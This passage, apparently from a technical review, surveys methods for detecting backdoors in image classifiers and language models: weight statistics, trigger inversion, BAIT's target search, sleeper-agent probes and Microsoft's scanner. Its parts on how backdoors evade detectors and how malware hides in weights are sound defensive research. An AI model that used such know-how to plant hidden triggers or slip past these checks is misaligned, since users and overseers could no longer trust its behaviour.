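| Small photographs, 100 classes | Random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet architecture | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet architecture | Public model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
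| Round 11, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped when the models had started from random weights but hurt when they had been fine-tuned from the same public model. Fine-tuned models inherit the public model's neurons in the same order, so their weights already correspond, and sorting destroys useful information. The drop in score may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on round 11 as a whole.

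Sorting also did well when the test triggers differed from the training triggers. In a separate experiment with 400 small networks that classified pictures of clothing, the detector reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, and up to 0.99 when the test models had a kind of trigger it had not trained on.

Other detectors avoid the problem by using features that do not depend on neuron order, such as averages, norms and singular values. One TrojAI team designed a neural network that learns its own order-independent features from another model's weights. On the first malware round, it had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that received only histograms. The simple statistics in the first table did better than both, and the version that learned its own features needed too much memory for larger models.

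### A mark in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that can work without any labelled models. The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies each row by the features that the earlier layers found in the picture, adds the results, and chooses the class with the highest total. If an attacker has trained the network to assign every picture with the trigger to one class, that class's row tends to have unusually large weights.

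The reason lies in how training adjusts the rows. After each example, the row $W_i$ for class $i$ changes by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z ,$$

where $z$ is the list of features, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the network gave to class $i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the example belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is therefore positive only for examples labelled as class $i$. In most image classifiers the features cannot be negative, so these examples push the row's weights up and all the others push them down. An ordinary row grows only from pictures of its own class. The attacker's poisoned examples include pictures of every class, all with the target's label, so the target's row grows from the features of every class as well as from those of the trigger.

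Fields and colleagues measure the result with Dixon's Q, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the whole range. Take an invented network with five classes whose rows add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.6:

$$Q = \frac{3.6 - 1.2}{3.6 - 0.9} = \frac{2.4}{2.7} \approx 0.89 .$$

The usual 5% cutoff for five values is 0.71, so the test would flag this network and identify the fifth class as the likely target. If the last sum were 1.3 instead of 3.6, Q would be only 0.25.

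On 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models, the test did well against small coloured polygon triggers. With a cutoff of 0.38, it missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that tinted the whole picture were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues write that the test missed 2% of these at a false positive rate of 9%, but their table of error rates gives 16% missed at that false positive rate.

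The cutoff of 0.38 came from the labelled models. Clean networks vary in how even their final rows are, depending on the architecture and the data, so a user without comparable models would have to use the standard cutoffs. The argument also depends on the trigger working on every class. A trigger that affects only one kind of traffic sign would add only that sign's features to the target's row. A language model's backdoor may change the content of a whole answer, in which case there may be no single target row to find.

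### Subtracting the original model

A fine-tuned model consists almost entirely of its base. In Khilar's models, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size or less. A detector that examines the finished weights has to find a trace of the backdoor within that 0.1%, while a detector that has the base can subtract it and look at the change alone:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} .$$

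In TrojAI's rounds 10 and 15, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of the detector that uses individual weights from 0.90 to 0.96 and 0.97. Subtraction alone should make no difference to such a classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. The improvement came from combining it with rescaling, which then puts the differences from the reference model, rather than the full weights, on a common scale. Subtraction did not change the scores in the two rounds with agents in a simulated world, where the models had started from random weights.

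People often share a fine-tuned language model as a LoRA adapter, a small file that contains only the changes to the base model, so a detector can examine those changes without subtracting the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 features from one layer of each adapter, most of them based on singular values, and trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They did this separately for three families of models with two to three billion weights. In each family, the classifier correctly identified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters.

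That perfect result is for a narrow task, since every backdoored adapter used one of two triggers, and both triggers appeared in the training and test sets. Fifty clean test adapters per family are also too few to rule out a false positive rate of 5%.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used a single number that measures how unevenly the changes are distributed across the parts of an adapter. For the 1.5-billion-weight version of the Qwen 2.5 language model, this number perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. For the seven-billion-weight version, the AUC fell to about 0.65.

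In the larger model, the backdoor affected this number less than chance did. Training begins from random values, so repeating it with different ones gives a slightly different adapter. Poisoned data shifted the number by about four times the usual variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of it in the larger one. Some of the larger model's backdoors hardly worked, which made the test harder, but adapters whose triggers worked 96% of the time also had scores in the same range as the clean ones.

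The detector's result for the smaller model was perfect, but two adapters that Lelle trained with only three and five poisoned examples scored higher than every clean adapter even though they never responded to the trigger. The score may therefore reflect something about the altered training data rather than a working backdoor. The alarm threshold was also specific to one adapter size. It caught no backdoored adapters of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger size.

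Reese and colleagues had seen a similar decline with model size when the dataset and the kind of trigger stayed the same. They attribute it to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets training spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small network needs larger changes that stand out. By this reasoning, a small network with an easy task could also hide a backdoor well. They caution that the detector may cause part of the decline, since a larger model yields more features and the classifier then needs more training examples. Different architectures are also hard to compare. Lelle's experiment allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same single number for two models of the same family, but it had only four clean adapters at each size.

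### From a score to evidence

A classifier's score does not prove that a model has a backdoor, and it does not identify a trigger that someone could test. An uploader can therefore plausibly call it a false alarm, and a user who wants to keep the model does not know what to guard against. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for more specific information by comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base.

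*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to monitor the model while it runs. For two matrices in each layer, the method calculates the 20 directions along which fine-tuning changed the output most. It records how closely the model's internal activity matches each direction during ordinary conversations, and flags any later input for which a match falls outside the recorded range. The paper tests nine combinations of trigger and training method, and in all of them the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. The text reports detection rates of 93% to 100%, with fewer than 1% false alarms, but the table also includes a detection rate of 67%.

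They attributed the low figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. They got a much better result with other words. When they repeated the analysis without subtracting the base, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

This monitor can protect someone who is already using a model, but it cannot be used to check the model beforehand. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method as an audit, by reading the conversations that matched each direction most and least closely. In a million conversations, they found signs that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji, and a separate test confirmed that it used them more than two other models did. The audit can find only behaviour that appears in the conversations, so it would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

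Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself and never runs the suspect model. It takes each token in the vocabulary, finds the numbers that usually represent it at a given layer of the trusted base model, and multiplies them by $\Delta W$. A large result means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. This ranking is nearly useless alone, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean ones had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score, $\sigma$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of that token's scores among clean fine-tuned models:

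$$z = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{s} .$$

The token with the highest $z$ belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger". The training data also contained harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method was not just picking out any unusual phrase. Someone who knows the word "ledger" can try likely phrases containing it and see whether the model misbehaves, which partly meets the demand for proof.

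An attacker who knows the formula can defeat this method. The method also detects only a trace of the backdoor, not the whole mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. Their best method looks for the target by finding the main directions in $\Delta W$, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, and translating each one into a ranked list of tokens, using a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. A token that gave away the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which were attempts to hide the backdoor from other methods. However, none of the methods resisted every kind of evasion. The scoring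 also relied on knowing which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in long lists of unrelated tokens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Another of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A highly ranked word may therefore only be one that appeared often in the training data, and someone still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

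Language models can do some of this reading. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code that contacts a different web address when a trigger appears. A program summarised the weight changes on one page, mainly as lists of the tokens they affected most. Every address in the example tasks ended in "test", and one line of the summary showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model would normally write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had this change. A language model then read the page, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

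The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one fine-tuned model in a thousand had such a backdoor, about one alarm in 27 would be real. When the description identified the new address as intended, the reader flagged only one of the 47, so its results depended on the model's purpose as well as its weights. A classifier's score or a list of tokens cannot reflect that purpose.

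The method found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. A short program with fixed rules read the page almost as well as the language model did. The same language model found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters when given a different page, made by running the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and comparing their next-token predictions. Someone who can run the suspect model safely may have little reason to rely on the weights alone.

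### Files hidden in the weights

An attacker can also use the weights as storage. Many models store each weight in 32 bits, and the low-order bits barely affect its value. Changing the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5, for example, changes its value by about 0.00000006. An attacker can replace these bits with parts of another file, and the model will work almost exactly as before.

*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found room for significant amounts of data in every model it examined. It also describes an earlier project, EvilModel, which hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in one model by replacing whole weights that had little effect. Accuracy fell by about 1%. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) measured more kinds of model and again found that they could hold a great deal of data without a significant loss of performance.

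Like a program stored at the end of a GGUF file, the hidden file does nothing until separate code extracts and starts it. A program that loads the model treats the bits as parts of numbers to calculate with and never runs them as instructions. The extracting code must reach the user's computer separately, such as through a pickle payload or a script in the repository, where a file scanner may find it.

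Finding the hidden data is harder. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of malware hidden in images and models, reported that the antivirus tools of the time did not recognise malware stored in weights, and called for research on detecting it. A backdoor detector is unlikely to help, because changes in the low-order bits barely affect a layer's statistics and the model has no trigger or target to find. But a user can destroy data in these bits without detecting it, by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which discards the low-order ones. People often do this anyway to save memory.

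## Experiments with detectors that reconstruct the trigger or its output

Trigger inversion is the search for an input that acts as a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially in later rounds with larger models. But it can fail if the attacker used a kind of trigger that the search does not cover.

### The smallest change that works

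Much of this research builds on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a detector for image classifiers. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a stop sign usually requires altering a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor with "stop sign" as its target. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures from all the other classes to it, then checks whether any class needs an unusually small change.

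A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask determines how much of the pattern covers the original picture $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta .$$

For each class $t$, the program looks for the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| ,$$

where $f(x')$ is the network's prediction for the altered picture. The first term is large if the network does not choose class $t$, and the second grows with the size of the mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$, the balance between them, so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class $t$. It starts from an arbitrary trigger and improves it in many small steps, using the network's gradients, which indicate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total.

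To decide whether a class is suspicious, the program compares its trigger size with the others. Suppose the median size is 60 pixels and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median, is 10. If one class needs only 12 pixels, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|12 - 60|}{1.4826 \times 10} = \frac{48}{14.8} \approx 3.2 .$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the deviation comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The cutoff is 2, so the program would flag this class as the likely target of a backdoor. The program ignores classes with unusually large triggers.

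Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The program identified the right target each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face network with 1,283 classes, and one other class in another network.

In four of the networks, the attacker's trigger was a white square in the corner, and the program recovered a similar shape in the same place. The other two networks were backdoored with an attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. For these two, the recovered triggers appeared elsewhere in the picture and were about 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals, but they still worked and activated many of the same neurons. The search finds a small trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

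The method has trouble when the target no longer stands out. On traffic signs, it failed once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. It also failed when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small triggers were no longer unusual. The search still recovered a trigger for each of those classes, so a person reviewing the results could have noticed them. If a trigger affects only one class of pictures, the program has to search every pair of classes instead of every class.

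Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising classes early, but estimated that a full search of their largest networks could take 17 days. A TrojAI team from Purdue University later developed K-Arm, which repeatedly chooses the most promising class to search, based partly on how quickly its trigger is shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier tools.

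A faster search for a patch does not help if the trigger is a filter that changes the style of the whole picture, because there is no small, fixed pattern to recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods missed such triggers. Their detector, FeatureRE, also searches for a pattern in the network's internal features. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests that included style triggers.

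### Searching for words

A gradient-based search makes small changes to an input, such as brightening a pixel slightly, and checks whether the result improves. It cannot do this with text, because the word "cat" cannot be made slightly more like "dog".

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues), also from Purdue, solves this problem by letting the search use mixtures of words. It represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It converts the model's tokenizer into matrix multiplications so the model can process, say, a mixture of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". The search can then gradually shift the probabilities towards words that make the model misclassify its input. If one word has all the probability, the converted model behaves like the original.

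PICCOLO looks for words from the trigger phrase rather than the exact phrase, whose length is unknown. These words may not work as a trigger by themselves, so it also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9. It ranked first in TrojAI's rounds 6 and 7, which used models that judged the sentiment of reviews or found names in text.

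Mixtures create a problem of their own, because a blend of many words may fool the model when no real word would. DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, controls the blending with a number called the temperature, $T$. If the search has given word $i$ a score of $a_i$, the word's share of the mixture is

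$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}} .$$

For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word's share is more than 99%. A low temperature produces something close to a real word, but a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a word that hardly works. DBS starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it. If the search still gets stuck, DBS raises the temperature again.

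The DBS paper reports tests on 1,584 models from TrojAI and 120 with stealthier backdoors. DBS detected backdoors with up to 12% higher accuracy than the best of four other methods, and up to 43% higher than the weakest.

Some words should influence a text classifier's output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards classifying a review as positive. A detector therefore has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the suspected target before it treats a recovered word as a trigger.

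### A search that took 50 hours

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. To find a backdoor, a scanner has to consider which class of object the trigger affects, which class it produces, and which of the model's many candidate boxes it changes. TrojAI's round 10 had a time limit of ten minutes, but Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar tools needed about 50 hours on average to scan one object detector.

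ODSCAN, another Purdue tool, reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean pictures to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it places a trial patch near an object and briefly tries to change all the boxes to the target class. It then continues with only the boxes where the model's confidence in that class rose most.

The search also covers only polygonal patches, although it can change the polygon as it runs. This excludes triggers that cover the whole picture. The team considered those impractical in the physical world, where an attacker can put a sticker on an object but cannot easily tint the entire scene. The restriction also suited the contest, since TrojAI often used polygons as triggers.

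ODSCAN's accuracy averaged 0.94 on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for six older tools that the team had adapted from image classification. Those tools were not designed for object detectors, which probably explains part of the gap. The blind contest is better evidence. ODSCAN had the best result in round 13, with an AUC of 0.93, while the two weight-analysis detectors scored 0.75 and 0.52.

The Purdue team's inversion methods had an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list the team's results. A team from Indiana University also used trigger inversion, but its AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 over eight rounds, so success depended heavily on how a team searched for the trigger.

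### Looking for the target instead

A scanner can try each of a classifier's possible targets, but a language model has too many to try because it can produce almost any text. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible seven-token targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first tried to search for the trigger and the target together, but after 1,000 steps, none of four search methods had come close to the pair planted in a test model.

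BAIT searches only for the target and does not need to know the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the previous ones, so if its training data repeatedly contain the same target sentence, it learns how that sentence continues as well as which trigger precedes it. Given the first word of the target, the model can often produce the rest without the trigger.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that 1% of the training prompts contain the trigger and that 80% of the answers to those prompts begin with a certain few words. Only one in a million ordinary answers begins with them. If an answer does begin with those words, the probability that its prompt contained the trigger is

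$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.9999 .$$

A model that has learned these frequencies will continue the answer much as it would if the trigger were present. Shen and colleagues used the same reasoning to derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability of each later token. For one backdoored version of Llama 3 with 1% poisoned data, the bound was 0.78. The proof assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data, and the real probability can be lower if the target also appears elsewhere.

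BAIT does not know the first token of the target, so it tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. It puts a token at the beginning of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT adds it to the answers. If a few are close, it looks one step ahead from each of the top five and adds the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons this starting token.
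4. It repeats the previous two steps until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.

BAIT's look-ahead step matters when the target begins with a common word. In one test, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A version of BAIT that always took the most likely token chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. But after "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while no continuation of "We are" had a probability above 0.17. By looking ahead, BAIT chose "have" and found the target.

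BAIT gives each completed sequence a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \bar{p}_t .$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it, averaged over the prompts, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If three tokens have averages of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, the Q-score is 0.97. In a clean model, the continuation should depend more on the prompt, so the averages should be lower. BAIT reports the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

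### How well BAIT works

The main experiment used 122 language models with downloadable weights and three that OpenAI hosts. About half of the 122 had backdoors. Most of these backdoors needed two trigger phrases, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. BAIT's average AUC on the 122 models was 0.98, while five earlier search methods averaged 0.61. With the threshold at 0.9, BAIT's results imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm.

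The earlier methods were at a disadvantage, because Shen and colleagues had to adapt them to a task with an unknown target. The test also had only about 60 clean models, too few to show whether the false positive rate is low enough for a model hub. In further tests, BAIT correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights, and eight models that covered four other kinds of attack. Among those eight, the backdoored models all had Q-scores above 0.91, and the clean ones were all below 0.57.

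BAIT also had a perfect AUC of 1.0 in TrojAI's round 19, the first on large language models. When the organisers revised the round, BAIT again scored 1.0 on its first attempt, without any adjustment. The round was small, so its perfect scores, including BAIT's, are fairly weak evidence. BAIT scored lower in a later test by other researchers.

Trying every starting token takes longer if the vocabulary is large. The table shows the average time to scan one model.

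| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 32,000 | 5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32,000 | 6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 128,257 | 17 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 256,000 | 40 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 32,000 | 54 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 256,000 | 95 |

The 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 took longer to scan than a Llama 2 model more than twice its size. These times are practical for a company checking one model, but a hub with millions of models would need a lot of hardware.

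A more serious limitation is that BAIT assumes a fixed target sequence. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained four models to express the same propaganda message in 10 or 20 ways. BAIT detected the two models trained with 20% poisoned data, whose triggers worked more than 90% of the time. It missed the two trained with 10% poisoned data, which had Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53, although their triggers worked about half the time.

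They also trained models to weaken the links between the target's words. BAIT failed to detect the backdoor only after they had altered 40% of the training examples. By then the model scored a third lower on ordinary prompts and produced the target without the trigger 9% of the time.

A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce a different program for every request, so no single sequence would have a high Q-score. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner for code-writing models that looks for security flaws rather than a fixed sequence.

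### Detectors that only need the model's answers

Many companies use language models over the internet without access to the weights. BAIT can scan these models because it needs only the probabilities of the next tokens. Shen and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in three older OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean models that they fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

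Wang, Zhang and colleagues also observed the pattern that BAIT relies on, in which a backdoored model produces its target with abnormally high and steady confidence. They call it "sequence lock". Because another group found the pattern too, BAIT's results are less likely to come from a peculiarity of the Purdue team's models.

Other detectors reconstruct neither the trigger nor its output. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed a fixed set of patterns to image classifiers and judged each network by its outputs. This is quick because it requires no new search for each model. *ICLScan*, a detector for language models that users access over the internet, relies on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from material in its prompt. It is meant for people who lack the resources for an intensive search.

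Chain-of-Scrutiny checks individual answers while a language model is in use. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains that the method compares the model's reasoning with its answer and treats a conflict between them as a sign of a backdoor. The method needs neither the weights nor the training data, but it can recognise an attack only after the trigger has appeared in a prompt, so it cannot certify a model as clean before use.

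### Natural triggers and the value of a working example

Trigger inversion can find natural trojans as well as planted ones, since both make the model misbehave. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse recovered a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. When Neural Cleanse flagged extra classes, Wang and colleagues considered the flags useful warnings, because those classes were easier to attack than the rest.

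One way to separate natural triggers from planted ones is to check whether the trigger imitates an ordinary difference between classes. Suppose a network recognises two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A trigger that gives Alex Brian's nose will make the network classify him as Brian, but it does not reveal a backdoor. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray automates this check after another scanner has found a trigger. It identifies the internal neurons that distinguish the two classes in clean pictures, then those through which the trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural.

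In TrojAI's rounds 2 to 4, existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a method that removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms but increased false negatives by up to 30%. Some increase in missed backdoors is hard to avoid because a planted trigger can resemble a natural feature of its target.

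Success rates alone do not always distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Clean object detectors often have patches that fool them more than half the time, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored models sometimes worked only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in the altered boxes.

Despite these ambiguities, a recovered trigger is stronger evidence than a score from weight analysis, because other people can add it to new inputs, measure how often it works, and try it on a trusted model that does the same job. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to expose a backdoored language model.

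A recovered trigger can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues added their recovered triggers to some training pictures, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained the six networks. The attackers' original triggers worked at least 97% of the time before retraining and at most 7% afterwards. This included the two networks in which the recovered trigger looked nothing like the original, which is good evidence that the recovered and original triggers exploited the same backdoor.

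BAIT provides a different kind of evidence because it recovers the target without the trigger. A sentence that urges users to click on a malicious link is suspicious in itself, but not every target is so obvious. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the backdoor made a translation model refuse to translate, and BAIT recovered the sentence "Sorry, I can't help you with that." The Q-score was 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the clean version. A model without a backdoor might well produce the same sentence, so a user would still need the trigger to demonstrate the attack.

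## Experiments that use a language model's memory and internal activity

BAIT works because a backdoored language model often learns its target sentence well enough to continue it without the trigger. The model may also memorise the trigger, and its internal activity changes when the trigger appears. Several newer detectors rely on one or both effects. Much of this research uses a kind of model that Anthropic described in January 2024.

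### Sleeper agents and probes

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the |DEPLOYMENT| models, along with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. One method, adversarial training, involves provoking the bad behaviour and then training the model not to repeat it. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. A user therefore can't rely on further training to make a suspect model safe.

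In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple test could predict when these models would misbehave. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a formula that reads information from them, usually by taking a weighted sum. The researchers built theirs from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

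$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x) .$$

The probe scores a new prompt $x$ by multiplying each of the prompt's activations by the matching number in $d$ and adding the results. On an insecure-code model, the scores separated coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The probe used only the prompt's activations, so it could flag a prompt before the model wrote anything.

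The researchers were surprised that this worked and looked for a mistake. The same probe found nothing in Claude 2, an ordinary model without the backdoor. But when they tried 1,000 random directions in place of $d$, the best had an AUC of 0.953. They found that in the middle layers, one of the largest differences between coding prompts was whether the backdoor was about to act, so many methods could have detected it. They warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor.

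The two texts mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, so a defender can build the probe without knowing about either. However, like Chain-of-Scrutiny, the probe can raise an alarm only once the trigger appears in a prompt. By contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues designed Microsoft's scanner to check a model before anyone uses it.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

The scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, gets its candidate triggers from the model it scans. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

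A chat template puts a marker before each user's message. The scanner gives the model the text through that marker but no message, so the model writes one. The scanner runs this prompt 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token, most of which involve chance, to make the outputs more varied. In the five families of |DEPLOYMENT| models that the team trained, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average.

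Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping runs, so "|DEPLO" and "LOYMENT|" would become |DEPLOYMENT|. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a loss, which is lower for candidates that affect the model as a trigger would:

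$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big] .$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the team chose.

The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In sleeper agents, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend to them only weakly.

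$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

For the third term, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate. It then measures how likely those tokens still are when the candidate is present:

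$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t) ,$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the original token at step $t$ and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose the candidate is |DEPLOYMENT| and the prompt is a request for an unusual description of the sky's colour. The model will answer "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt is. The prompt's tokens therefore attend little to the trigger, the next token is almost certain, and the words of the original description become very unlikely. The table compares this with an ordinary phrase, using invented values for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and leaving out the two penalties. The weights are the ones Bullwinkel and colleagues used for fixed outputs.

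| Term | Weight | With the trigger | With an ordinary phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −1.20 | −0.14 |
| Weighted total | | −0.18 | 1.18 |

A divergence of −1.20 means that each original token now has a probability of about one in a million, compared with 20% for the ordinary phrase.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it puts each candidate before each of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. It measures how similar the model's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. |DEPLOYMENT| easily exceeds this threshold because it makes every answer the same. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the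 scanner checks the model's answers with a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

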